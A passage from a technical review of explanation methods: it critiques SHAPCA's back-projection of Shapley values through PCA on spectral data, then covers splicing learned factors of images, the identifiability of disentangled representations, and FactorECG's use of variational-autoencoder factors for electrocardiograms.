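On the Raman data, the average similarity of the forest's explanations rose from 0.715 with the baseline to 0.820 with SHAPCA for the healthy class, and from 0.759 to 0.842 for lesions. Similarity rose much more on the reflectance data, from 0.694 to 0.992 for muscle and from 0.334 to 0.971 for bone cement. The table gives the similarity of explanations for individual spectra and the classifiers' accuracy.

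| Data and classifier | Accuracy, original wavelengths | Accuracy, sparse components | Similarity, SHAP | Similarity, SHAPCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raman, forest | 0.740 | 0.723 | 0.573 | 0.622 |
| Raman, support vector | 0.757 | 0.681 | −0.068 | 0.242 |
| Reflectance, forest | 0.945 | 0.936 | 0.691 | 0.982 |
| Reflectance, support vector | 0.993 | 0.972 | 0.371 | 0.459 |

Mean accuracy over 100 runs fell in all four of *SHAPCA*'s comparisons, although the paper's introduction describes the method as "maintaining (or improving) predictive accuracy". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the drop when they present the results. The confidence intervals overlap only for the random forest on the Raman data, which lost 1.7 percentage points. The support vector classifier lost 7.6 points on the Raman data, and its error rate on the reflectance data rose from 0.7% to 2.8%.

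Zhang and colleagues drew their maps from the forest, partly because its explanations were more stable, but this choice lowers accuracy further. On the reflectance data, the model they explain is wrong 6.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% for a support vector classifier on the original wavelengths.

### Credit for an input the model never uses

Back-projection can also misidentify which inputs matter. For example, two wavelengths with intensities $x_1$ and $x_2$ can be described by the level and difference components used earlier, $z_1 = (x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $z_2 = (x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$.

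Suppose the classifier has learned $g(z) = \tfrac{3}{\sqrt{2}}(z_1 + z_2)$. Substituting the definitions of the components gives $3x_1$. The pipeline's output therefore does not depend on $x_2$.

At the input (2, 2), the component scores are $z_1 = 2\sqrt{2}$ and $z_2 = 0$. Relative to an input of zero, the first component contributes all 6 units of the output. Both wavelengths have a loading of $1/\sqrt{2}$ in that component, so back-projection gives each of them $6/\sqrt{2} \approx 4.24$. On the map, $x_2$ looks as important as $x_1$, although changing $x_2$ would have no effect on the output.

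The two scores also add up to 8.49, but the output is 6. True Shapley values sum to the prediction. The eScience Center, a Dutch research-software institute, warns in a blog post that this property is usually lost when people convert the SHAP values of PCA features into scores for the original features.

The two wavelengths get equal scores at every input and for every possible model, including one that uses only $x_2$, because every loading in the example has the same absolute value. Real loadings vary more, and sparsity helps. If each wavelength belonged to just one component, a model that used the component would have to use all its wavelengths, and nothing could cancel out. The risk comes from wavelengths that share several components, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how much their 10 components overlap.

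### The exact route for linear models

For a linear model there is an exact way back to the original features. It starts from the model's coefficients instead of its Shapley values. Let $V$ be the matrix of ordinary PCA loadings, with one column for each component, so that the scores are $Z = XV$. If the model multiplies the scores by coefficients $\gamma$, its predictions are

$$Z\gamma = (XV)\gamma = X(V\gamma),$$

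and the coefficients of the original features are $\beta = V\gamma$. In the example, both component coefficients are $3/\sqrt{2}$. Multiplying them by the signed loadings and adding up gives $\beta_1 = 1.5 + 1.5 = 3$ and $\beta_2 = 1.5 - 1.5 = 0$, which is correct.

Keeping the signs would not fix SHAPCA's formula. At (2, 2) the second component's contribution is zero, so multiplying it by the negative loading for $x_2$ still gives zero, and both wavelengths still get 4.24. But the second component's coefficient is not zero, and that coefficient cancels out $x_2$.

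A linear regression on component scores is called principal component regression. In the doctoral thesis *Opening the Black Box*, Attolico (2025) used it to estimate Singapore's GDP growth for the current quarter, before official figures were available. Attolico ran PCA on about seventy economic and social indicators going back to 1990, then fitted a ridge regression, which is a linear regression that penalizes large coefficients, to the scores. The penalty changes the values of $\gamma$, but $\beta = V\gamma$ remains exact.

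Attolico refitted the model every quarter from 2017 to mid-2023 and averaged the converted coefficients. The change in industrial production had the largest average coefficient, at 0.595, followed by taxes less subsidies at 0.326 and companies' gross operating surplus at 0.315. The coefficients also keep their signs. For example, an indicator from Singapore's compulsory savings fund has a coefficient of −0.166.

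These coefficients also give Shapley values directly. *Explaining dimensionality reduction results using Shapley values* (2021) gives the formula for a linear model as $\phi_j = \beta_j\,(x_j - E[x_j])$, the coefficient times the feature's value minus its average, so a feature with a coefficient of zero has a Shapley value of zero.

Dropping components changes the model itself, so even an exact explanation can surprise a reader. If the analyst in the example kept only the first component, with the same coefficient, the model would become $1.5x_1 + 1.5x_2$ and would depend equally on both wavelengths. Absolute loadings produce the same map for this model as for $3x_1$, but the map is right only for this model. In Attolico's results, merchandise imports and exports have similar coefficients, 0.268 and 0.244. The model weights them almost equally, but this may be partly because they move together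 and share components, so it is weak evidence that they matter equally to the economy.

With sparse PCA, the weights that compute the scores can differ from the loadings. The exact route then has to use those weights.

### Why a forest has no such formula

A forest has no coefficients to convert. Its trees split on conditions such as whether $z_1$ is above some threshold, so the effect of a component depends on its own value and on the values of the other components.

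Suppose a single tree splits once on the first component, giving 1 if $x_1 + x_2$ is greater than 3 and 0 otherwise. We again measure contributions from an input of zero. At (2, 2) the output is 1, and neither wavelength could exceed the threshold alone, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. At (4, 2) the output is also 1, but $x_1$ exceeds the threshold alone and $x_2$ does not, so their Shapley values are 1 and 0.

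The loadings are the same for both inputs, and so is the component explanation, in which the first component gets 1 and the second gets 0. A formula that uses only these numbers must therefore give the same answer in both cases, and will be wrong in at least one.

A better approximation also uses the input values. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) describes a rule that divides each component's contribution in proportion to what each input added to its score:

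$$\phi_j = \sum_k \phi_k\,\frac{w_{kj}(x_j - b_j)}{z_k - z_k^{b}},$$

where $b$ is the baseline input and $z_k^{b}$ is its score. For the model $3x_1$ at the input (2, 1), the components contribute 4.5 and 1.5. The rule gives $x_1$ a total of 3 + 3 = 6 and $x_2$ a total of 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, as it should. For the tree at (4, 2) it gives 2/3 and 1/3, which is closer to the true values than an equal division but still not right.

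*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) extends this rule to chains that mix linear models, trees and neural networks. The contributions still add up to the correct total at every stage. The rule is undefined when a component's score equals its baseline, as at (2, 2), where $z_2$ is zero and the fraction becomes 0/0. Chen and colleagues treat such fractions as zero, which would give each wavelength a contribution of 3. They also average over many baselines, so a score that exactly equals one of them has little effect on the result.

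Another option is to treat the encoder and the forest as one function of the wavelengths and estimate its Shapley values directly, so that an unused wavelength would get no credit. This brings back the heavy computation and near-duplicate wavelengths that SHAPCA was meant to avoid, but doing it for a few spectra would show how far off the back-projected maps are. Zhang and colleagues report no such comparison.

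### Cheaper rankings of features

Back-projection does less harm when the aim is only to choose a useful set of features. Liu and Barnard (2021), in *Fast derivation of Shapley based feature importances through feature extraction methods*, used it to save computing time. They predicted the Fermi level energy of graphene oxide from 390 physical features of 1,617 samples. They reduced the features to 50 principal components, trained models on these components, and calculated their Shapley values. Each original feature's score was its total contribution across the components, normalised by the root mean square of its component values.

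Training a random forest on the components was about 5.5 times as fast as training it on the original spectra. Using components saved the most time for models without a specialised SHAP algorithm. Explaining a kernel ridge regression, a nonlinear relative of ridge regression, took 32 seconds instead of 551.

Liu and Barnard then compared this ranking with one from a model trained on all 390 features. The two rankings shared fewer than half of their top features, but forests trained on either list performed equally well once the lists were longer than about 42 features. The top ten features in one list had an average correlation of 0.793 with the top ten in the other, so the rankings mostly contained different members of the same groups. This hardly matters for choosing features, though the method did noticeably worse with ridge regression and was less reliable for very short lists. The low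 overlap is a poor result if the goal is to find out which features a particular model uses.

### Consistency across training runs

The graphene result also shows why consistency is hard to interpret. When features nearly duplicate each other, two equally accurate models can rely on different ones, so faithful explanations of those models should differ. Zhang and colleagues give this reason for the baseline's low similarity on bone cement, which differs from living tissue in so many parts of the spectrum that the choice of wavelengths is close to arbitrary. The baseline's score of 0.334 may therefore accurately reflect differences among the five models.

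SHAPCA's higher scores have at least two possible causes. Its classifiers may really be more alike because the components remove the choice between neighbouring wavelengths, which would be a real benefit. But back-projection can also make different models look alike. In the two-wavelength example, suppose one model gets all 6 units from $z_1$, the sum of the intensities, and another gets all 6 from $z_2$, the difference. The cosine similarity between their component explanations is 0, but after back-projection through absolute loadings, both maps are (4.24, 4.24) and their similarity is 1. Comparing the component explanations before back-projection, or adding up the baseline's scores within each band, would help separate the two causes.

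A method that highlighted the same band for every model would be perfectly consistent but explain nothing. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of how researchers define such properties, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) treat faithfulness and robustness as separate. They define robustness by small changes to the input, and the same distinction applies when the training data change, as in Zhang and colleagues' work. Attolico's coefficients are faithful but less consistent. They describe each fitted model exactly, but the 95% interval for taxes less subsidies is 0.365 wide, which is more than the coefficient itself.

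Ribeiro, Melquiades and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Model eXplainer*, measured faithfulness and stability separately on eight sets of X-ray and gamma-ray spectra. Their method, SMX, divides the spectrum into zones chosen by experts and summarises each by its first principal component. They tested faithfulness by deletion, blanking out whole zones instead of pixels, and stability by rerunning the explanation with different random seeds. For support vector classifiers, SMX was significantly more stable than permutation importance, but the two did not differ detectably in faithfulness.

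Agreement with chemistry cannot replace a faithfulness test either. For neural networks, SMX's rankings matched the zones that experts considered plausible much better than SHAP's did, but SHAP scored significantly higher on faithfulness. The comparison used only eight datasets, and SMX had an advantage in matching the experts because it works only with zones they had defined. Still, the result weakens one of the main arguments for SHAPCA's maps, that the highlighted bands correspond to known tissue components.

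Zhang and colleagues did not run a faithfulness test. One suitable test would follow *SpecReX* (2025), which uses artificial Raman spectra with a known peak that separates the classes and a spurious one that the model should ignore. Another option is a blanking test on the real spectra, preferably with more than one measure, because *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

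## Attributing predictions to learned factors: sprites, digits and faces

Zhang and colleagues converted their component explanations back into wavelengths because specialists can interpret wavelengths. Hardly anyone can interpret pixels, so De Mijolla and colleagues leave their attributions in the explanatory features, such as the size of a shape or the age of a face, rather than converting them into pixel scores. They need the decoder earlier, to make the images they run the classifier on.

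### Splicing the factors of two images

The method explains a finished classifier that takes in pixels. To find the payoff of a set of factors $S$ for an image $x$, the analyst

1. encodes $x$ and a second image $x'$, picked at random from the data;
2. makes a new list of factors, with those in $S$ from $x$ and the rest from $x'$;
3. decodes this list into an image;
4. runs the classifier on the image and records the probability of class $y$;
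5. repeats the process with many other images $x'$ and averages the probabilities.

The average is the payoff that goes into the Shapley formula:

$$\tilde v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Bigl[f_y\Bigl(\tilde{x}\bigl(z_S(x) \sqcup z_{\bar S}(x')\bigr)\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $f_y$ is the classifier's probability for class $y$, $\bar S$ is the set of factors outside $S$, the symbol $\sqcup$ joins the two partial lists into one, and $\tilde x$ is the decoder.

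In one example, each picture shows a sprite, a simple white shape on a black background. The sprite is small or large, and it sits at the bottom, just below the middle or at the top. All six combinations are equally common. A classifier outputs 1 if the top half of the picture is empty and 0 otherwise. It outputs 1 for both sizes at the bottom and for the small sprite just below the middle. It outputs 0 for the large sprite just below the middle, which reaches into the top half, and for both sizes at the top.

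The output for a large sprite at the bottom is 1, while the average output with no factors fixed is 3/6, or 0.5. Fixing only the position raises the average to 1, and fixing only the size lowers it to 1/3. Position gets the average of the changes from fixing it first, 1 − 1/2, and fixing it after size, 1 − 1/3, which is about 0.58. Size likewise gets the average of 1/3 − 1/2 and 0, about −0.08. The two values add up to 0.5, the difference between this output and the average. Size gets a negative value because large sprites reach the top half more often, although this one doesn't.

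When $S$ contains every factor, nothing comes from the second image and the payoff is $f_y(\tilde x(z(x)))$. The Shapley values therefore add up to the prediction for the reconstruction of $x$ minus the average prediction for reconstructed images, and the calculation never uses the prediction for $x$ itself.

De Mijolla and colleagues estimated each Shapley value from 10,000 random draws, or 5,000 for faces. They also averaged the values over whole datasets, using each image's true label as $y$. These global values sum to the model's accuracy minus the accuracy that class frequencies alone would give.

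### Frequencies as explanatory features

The simplest encoder in de Mijolla and colleagues' experiments is a Fourier transform, which involves no learning. It rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from uniform brightness to stripes that repeat every two pixels. There are as many patterns as pixels, and the inverse transform restores the image with no reconstruction error.

De Mijolla and colleagues used it to compare two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. One was trained normally and the other was trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image that people barely notice but that can alter a model's prediction. For a photograph of a horse, the ordinary classifier relied partly on high frequencies (fine detail), while the robust one used only low frequencies (large-scale structure). They then computed a perturbation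 for each model, changing no colour value by more than 8/255 of its range. The ordinary classifier switched from "horse" to "ship", and the Shapley values attributed the mistake to high frequencies. The robust classifier's prediction did not change.

The same difference appeared across the whole dataset and on larger photographs. For the photographs, de Mijolla and colleagues grouped the 224 × 224 wave patterns into 25 frequency bands, which greatly reduced the computation. For a classifier of textures such as "banded" and "woven", the attributions peaked at particular high frequencies, which correspond to the regular patterns in the images.

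An engineer can use such a result, but a frequency band means little to most people. Splicing also creates strange pictures here, such as the coarse outline of a horse with the fine detail of a ship. Both classifiers were tested on such hybrids, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any single value.

### How a variational autoencoder separates factors

Factors like "size" and "position" need an encoder that gives each of them its own coordinate. Researchers call such a representation disentangled. The usual tool is the variational autoencoder, or VAE. For each factor, its encoder outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and the decoder receives a random draw from that normal distribution. Training maximises

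$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\bigl[\log p(x|z)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of $x$ from the draws. The KL divergence in the second term measures how far $q(z|x)$, the encoder's distribution for this image, is from $p(z)$, a fixed prior in which the factors are independent and each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The divergence is zero when the encoder outputs mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image, but then the factors carry no information. The second term is in effect a penalty on the information the factors carry. A standard VAE has $\beta = 1$, and a β-VAE uses a larger $\beta$, which increases the penalty.

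In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) examined which information a model encodes when its capacity is limited. They used dSprites, a synthetic dataset of white sprites that differ in shape, scale, orientation and horizontal and vertical position. They gave a simplified model the true factors and slowly raised the amount of information it could pass to the decoder, measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each). Below 5 nats, the model passed on only the two positions, since drawing a sprite even a few pixels off causes a large pixel-by-pixel error. It began to encode scale at about 6 nats. The reconstructions showed the right shape at 15.4 nats and the right orientation at 23.8.

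Burgess and colleagues suggest that this helps to separate the factors. Position is worth encoding more precisely than rotation, but the encoder can set only one precision per coordinate, through $\sigma_i$, so it does better to put them in different coordinates.

A high $\beta$ also makes reconstructions worse. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, found out why by splitting the KL term, averaged over the dataset, into three parts:

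$$\underbrace{I_q(z;n)}_{\text{information}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\Bigl(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Bigr)}_{\text{total correlation}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\bigr)}_{\text{distance from the prior}} .$$

The information term measures how much the factors reveal about which image $n$ they came from. Penalising it discards detail that the decoder needs. Total correlation measures the dependence among the factors across the dataset and is zero when they are independent. The last term keeps each factor's overall distribution close to the prior. Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE multiplies only the total correlation by $\beta$. In their tests, it separated the factors better than a β-VAE and modelled the data better. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) also attributes β-VAE's poor reconstructions to penalising the information term.

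*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) attributes the separation to a common simplification, in which the encoder adds noise to each factor separately, so independence may not be the main cause. The simplification pushes the decoder to respond to different factors in perpendicular directions, which makes it behave much like PCA around any one image. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024) shows that with a linear decoder, the best factors are the principal components, apart from their order and signs, provided the components have different variances. If two have the same variance, their axes can be rotated without making the fit worse.

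### Two rules with known answers

De Mijolla and colleagues first tested learned factors on dSprites, with a rule in place of a trained classifier. The rule sorts pictures into six classes by the number of white pixels in the top half, so a correct explanation should attribute the class to vertical position and scale. These two factors had by far the largest global values when the factors came from a publicly available β-TCVAE, while shape, orientation and horizontal position had little influence. A heatmap over pixels could not have separated scale from shape. For a sprite of maximum size at the bottom of the picture, vertical position was the main reason for the lowest class and scale had a negative value, as in the calculation above.

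According to the appendix, de Mijolla and colleagues rotated the latent representation before computing the values, so that its position factors lined up with the horizontal and vertical axes. They probably did this because the two positions matter equally for reconstruction. In Burgess and colleagues' experiment, the positions always took equal shares of the information, so nothing in the training fixes their axes. Without the rotation, the attribution for vertical position would probably have been split between two diagonal factors. The test therefore supports the Shapley calculation, but it is weaker because someone who knew the right answer had to adjust the factors.

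The second rule detects whether a handwritten MNIST digit contains a hole, meaning background pixels cut off from the edge of the picture. The encoder was a JointVAE, which has a discrete factor for the digit and continuous factors for handwriting. Digit value had the largest global effect, which makes sense because 0, 6, 8 and 9 almost always have a hole and 1, 3, 5 and 7 almost never do. Writing style mattered because some people close the top of a 4, and stroke thickness mattered because a thick line can fill a hole.

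Here the factors were not cleanly separated. Changing stroke thickness also changed the size of the hole, and changing the writing style could turn a 7 into a 9. Some of the importance attributed to "writing style" may therefore be due to the digit itself. De Mijolla and colleagues describe the effect on the explanation as small, and the overall ranking is plausible, but a reader who saw only the bar chart would not know that the label "writing style" was partly wrong.

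### Faces and the "attractive" label

CelebA is a dataset of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, with labels for 40 attributes such as "eyeglasses" and "smiling". De Mijolla and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the label "attractive", which about half the photographs have. They chose this label because age, gender and skin tone influence it but should not influence a fair model. The network was right for 78.7% of test photographs.

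For faces, de Mijolla and colleagues used STGAN instead of a VAE. STGAN is an image-editing network trained to change selected attributes in a photograph and leave the rest alone. To replace a person's hair colour with that of someone in a second photograph, it edits the first photograph directly, without first reducing it to a short list of factors. Everything the chosen attributes do not cover goes into one extra factor, called "unlabelled". To vary this factor, the researchers take a different photograph and edit its labelled attributes to match the original's.

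Gender had the largest influence of any named attribute across the dataset, and age, eyeglasses and blond hair also mattered. The labels are biased, since women in CelebA are more than twice as likely as men to be labelled "attractive". For one young man whom the network classified as not attractive, being male supported the prediction and being young counted against it. For another man, whom it classified as attractive, the explanation attributed much of the prediction to the unlabelled factor, so the named attributes account for only part of it.

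The result for the attribute "young" needs more caution. Editing this attribute hardly changed the first man's face visibly, but it changed the prediction considerably. De Mijolla and colleagues ran the classifier on a series of edited faces, saw the same effect, and concluded that the classifier uses this pattern. But STGAN had produced those faces too. If its edits leave faint traces in the pixels, the classifier may be responding to those traces rather than to signs of age. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was sensitive to this kind of invisible detail. Comparing real photographs of younger and older people with otherwise similar attributes would be a better check. Latent SHAP explains a similar classifier without editing images.

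As a separate check, De Mijolla and colleagues trained the same kind of network to predict "mouth slightly open". The network was 91.8% accurate, and the attribution went mainly to the attribute of that name. This is good evidence that the method can find the right attribute when the change is visible and confined to one part of the face. Gender is harder because an edit to it may change make-up, hair and face shape together.

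### Three ways to get a wrong explanation

If the decoder does not fully restore the input, the Shapley values can leave part of a prediction unexplained. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 but gives its blurred reconstruction only 0.6. The Shapley values account for the 0.6, and the chart does not show the missing 0.3. The gap would be largest for a model that relies on fine detail, as the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier does, because blurring removes that detail. Raising $\beta$ to make the factors more readable makes this problem worse. The rebuilding test would reveal the gap, but de Mijolla and colleagues report no such test for their VAEs.

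Even with a perfect decoder, combining factors from two inputs can produce a combination that is rare or absent in the data. This isn't a problem in dSprites, which contains every combination of factors. But if nearly everyone with blond hair in a dataset of faces is a woman, taking hair colour from one photograph and gender from another produces many blond men, and the classifier's output for them may not reflect how it treats the photographs it normally receives. A penalty on total correlation helps by encouraging the factors to be independent, since any combination of truly independent factors can occur.

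The third error is a factor with several meanings. If a factor labeled "writing style" also controls which digit appears, its Shapley value still correctly measures the effect of changing that coordinate, but the reader attributes the effect to the wrong cause. Detecting this error requires some independent knowledge of what the factors should be.

### Why images alone cannot settle the factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee the right factors from unlabelled data alone. Let $z$ be two or more independent factors that generate the images. The theorem states that there are infinitely many invertible functions $h$ such that $h(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, while every coordinate of $h(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$:

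$$\frac{\partial h_i(z)}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i, j, \text{ almost everywhere.}$$

The case of two normally distributed factors is easy to picture. Let $z_1$ be a sprite's size and $z_2$ its height in the picture, both standardised, and rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

$$\hat z_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \hat z_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The new factors are also independent, with the same normal distributions. A decoder that first undoes the rotation generates the same images with the same frequencies, so no amount of data can show which pair is "size" and "height". The theorem also covers distributions that change under rotation, such as the uniform distribution, but the functions $h$ are more complicated for these.

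The choice of axes changes the attribution, as it did with the level and difference components earlier. If a model outputs height alone, then at $z_1 = z_2 = 2$ height gets all the credit when we use the first pair, but $\hat z_1$, a mixture of size and height, gets all of it when we use the second.

The theorem rules out success without assumptions about both the model and the data, but Locatello and colleagues point out that real data may have structure that a method can exploit. They tested how well the usual assumptions work by training more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, seven datasets, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A run with a poor setting often scored higher than one with a good setting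 because of a lucky seed, and no score that could be computed without labels reliably identified the good runs.

They also found a problem for splicing. Stronger penalties generally made the random draws of the factors less correlated, but in all but one of the methods examined, they made the encoder's means, which people normally use as the representation, more correlated.

### Adding a few labels

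In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained over 52,000 models and found that 100 labelled images, or 0.01% of dSprites, were enough to pick out well-disentangled ones. Using the labels during training worked better than using them only to select models. The approach still worked when 10% of the label values were random, when annotators used only five levels for each factor, or when they labelled only two factors. It seems better to label many factors roughly than a few precisely.

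This adds only modest work when the goal is explanation, because somebody has to name the factors anyway. But annotators can label only the factors they recognise, so the method helps least when nobody knows what the factors should be.

Weaker hints can also work. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) uses pairs of images that share some factors, with no record of which ones. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) analyses when such pairs, partial labels or rankings are sufficient. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) proves that a VAE can recover the factors if their distribution depends on a second observed variable, such as the time of a recording. Such proofs assume unlimited data, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that they give practitioners no guidance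 on how much is enough.

### Assuming more about how factors work

Recent work looks for assumptions that would make labels unnecessary. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, drop the requirement that factors be statistically independent. Instead, they require each factor to change the image in its own direction. If $g$ is the function that generates the image, then

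$$\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_i}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j} = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq j .$$

They add a technical condition on how these directions vary and require every combination of factor values to be possible. Under these assumptions, they prove that the data determine the factors up to their order and the scale on which each is measured.

A sprite's position shows why it matters that any value of one factor can occur with any value of another. Horizontal and vertical movement change the image in perpendicular directions, but if their effects are equally strong, so does movement along the two diagonals. The requirement distinguishes the two pairs because the possible positions fill a square. Any horizontal position can occur with any vertical one, but a sprite in a corner is at the extreme of one diagonal and can only be in the middle of the other. The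 requirement would also make splicing safe, since every spliced combination would be a possible input.

The proof is compatible with the impossibility result, which only excludes learning without assumptions, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge to that result. Their experiments support the idea that perpendicular effects matter. They gave a β-VAE a more flexible encoder, which removed the pressure towards perpendicular effects but kept that towards independence. On dSprites, the mutual information gap fell from 0.107 to 0.044. This score runs from 0 to 1 and compares how informative the best and second-best coordinates are about each true factor. Even the best method they tested, β-TCVAE, averaged only 0.178, so an off-the-shelf model is far from guaranteed to have clean factors, even for simple sprites.

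*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) also defines factors by how they act on the observations. Its guarantees apply to groups of factors, which may be the most an analyst can expect when several attributes always act together.

In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether repeated training gives the same representation from whether that representation matches the true factors. SHAPCA's similarity scores concern only the first question. Nelson and colleagues prove that the representation can also approximately match the true factors if the factors are independent and not normally distributed, if changes in the factors produce roughly proportional changes in the data, and if the autoencoder reconstructs its inputs perfectly.

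Their method is an ordinary autoencoder followed by independent component analysis, which rotates the factors to make them as independent as possible. Across four image datasets, it averaged 0.65 on a score for whether each coordinate encodes a single factor, against 0.59 for β-VAE and 0.58 for β-TCVAE. On the only dataset of real photographs, which show a robot arm, β-TCVAE did better (0.51 against 0.44). Nelson and colleagues used the true factors to choose each model's settings, so these are best-case scores that a user without labels would not get.

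Disentanglement scores can be misleading. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) built artificial encoders with known faults and found that every common score fails in at least one ordinary situation. When the true factors are strongly correlated, a widely used correlation score can reach 0.97 for an encoder that mixes them. Another score is perfect even after the encoder has lost nine of ten factors. Simon and colleagues use the correlation score for dependent factors, but they also use a second measure, and their unconstrained models scored poorly on both.

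Sometimes there is no single right list of factors to recover. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit described by temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and current and resistance determine voltage, so an encoder that found only temperature and current would lose no information. But an engineer used to reasoning about voltage would still want it in the explanation.

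## Making the model predict through learned factors: electrocardiograms

De Mijolla and colleagues explain a classifier that takes pixels as input, so an imperfect decoder can leave part of a prediction unexplained. A classifier that takes the factors as input avoids this problem. It can't use anything the encoder discards, so the lost information lowers its accuracy rather than making the explanation incomplete.

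*Inherently explainable deep neural network-based interpretation of electrocardiograms using variational auto-encoders* (van de Leur, Bos and colleagues, 2022) describes FactorECG, which applies this idea to electrocardiograms (ECGs). An ECG records the heart's electrical activity from 12 angles, called leads. Each heartbeat produces a P wave as the upper chambers contract, a QRS complex as the lower chambers (the ventricles) contract, and a T wave as the ventricles recover. A heatmap that highlights the QRS complex does not show whether its height, width or shape affected the model's prediction.

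### Twenty-one factors for a heartbeat

Van de Leur and colleagues used 1,144,331 ECGs from 251,473 patients at the University Medical Center Utrecht. They reduced each recording to a median beat, a single typical heartbeat in all 12 leads, and trained a β-VAE to compress and rebuild these beats. The training used no diagnoses. The β-VAE used only 21 of its 32 available factors.

To show what a factor does, they first set all the factors to zero, which makes the decoder draw the average heartbeat. They then vary one factor in steps from −5 to 5, decode the factors at each step, and overlay the resulting heartbeats, with high values in red and low values in blue. Clinicians can also adjust the factors in an online tool.

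Factor 10, the easiest to interpret, has a correlation of 0.96 with heart rate, even though the autoencoder sees only one beat. As the factor rises, the interval from the QRS complex to the end of the T wave changes and the T wave of the previous beat comes into view. Factor 8 reflects the delay between the P wave and the QRS complex, and factors 25, 26 and 30 reflect slow conduction through the ventricles. Factors 1 and 5 show ST elevation, a raised stretch after the QRS complex that can indicate a heart attack. Some rare patterns, such as Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, need two factors. This syndrome, in which an extra pathway activates the ventricles early, appears in factors 8 and 12 together.

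Van de Leur and colleagues then used the factors as inputs to ordinary statistical models. They fitted a separate logistic regression for each of 35 common diagnostic statements. They used boosted decision trees, which they explained with Shapley values, for two harder tasks: predicting death within a year and detecting an ejection fraction below 35%, which means the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat.

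The table compares these models with an unrestricted neural network. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Task | Patients in test | AUROC, factors | AUROC, network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic statements (average) | 965 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Low ejection fraction | 5,669 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Death within a year | 70,979 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

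In the explanation for low ejection fraction, inverted T waves and a fast heart rate raised the predicted risk, as expected, but so did ST elevation. The model was therefore partly detecting acute heart attacks, which are common in a large hospital but rare among people being screened. Van de Leur and colleagues warn that such a model could do worse in the general population.

### What the compression loses

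For some diagnostic statements, the gap between the factors and the network is much larger than the average. For left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the main pumping chamber, the AUROC was 0.82 with the factors and 0.97 with the network. For low QRS voltage, it was 0.80 and 0.96. Both diagnoses depend on the height of the QRS complex, and van de Leur and colleagues think the gap arises because the autoencoder does not always reproduce the height of the R wave, the tall spike in the complex. Left anterior fascicular block, a conduction fault in the left ventricle, shows a similar gap (0.84 against 0.97).

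AUROC can also be high for a rare condition even when most of the patients a model flags are healthy. The area under the precision–recall curve penalises these false alarms, and by this measure the network did better than the factors on 18 of the 21 diagnoses tested. For hypertrophy, the network scored 0.63, the rule-based software already in clinical use scored 0.32, and the factors scored 0.15.

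The autoencoder learned mainly from common kinds of heartbeat. The average correlation between an original beat and its reconstruction was 0.90, but it was 0.62 to 0.70 for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, and for ST elevation that suggested a heart attack. The test set contained two cases of ventricular tachycardia, too few to show whether poor reconstruction makes this rhythm harder to detect.

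The median beat also removes anything that changes from one beat to the next, including premature beats and second-degree AV block, in which some signals from the upper chambers fail to reach the ventricles. The unrestricted network also received only the median beat, so the comparison does not show the effect of losing this information.

In *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025) measured the losses one step at a time. They used 1.17 million ECGs from a Boston hospital, and added 2.2 million from Brazil to train their best autoencoder, which used 80 factors. The ResNet in the table is an ordinary neural network.

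| Model and input | Age, average error in years | Sex, AUROC | Death within five years, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, full 10-second recording | 7.50 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, median beat | 7.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| ResNet, reconstructed median beat | 8.33 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Small neural network, factors | 8.38 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
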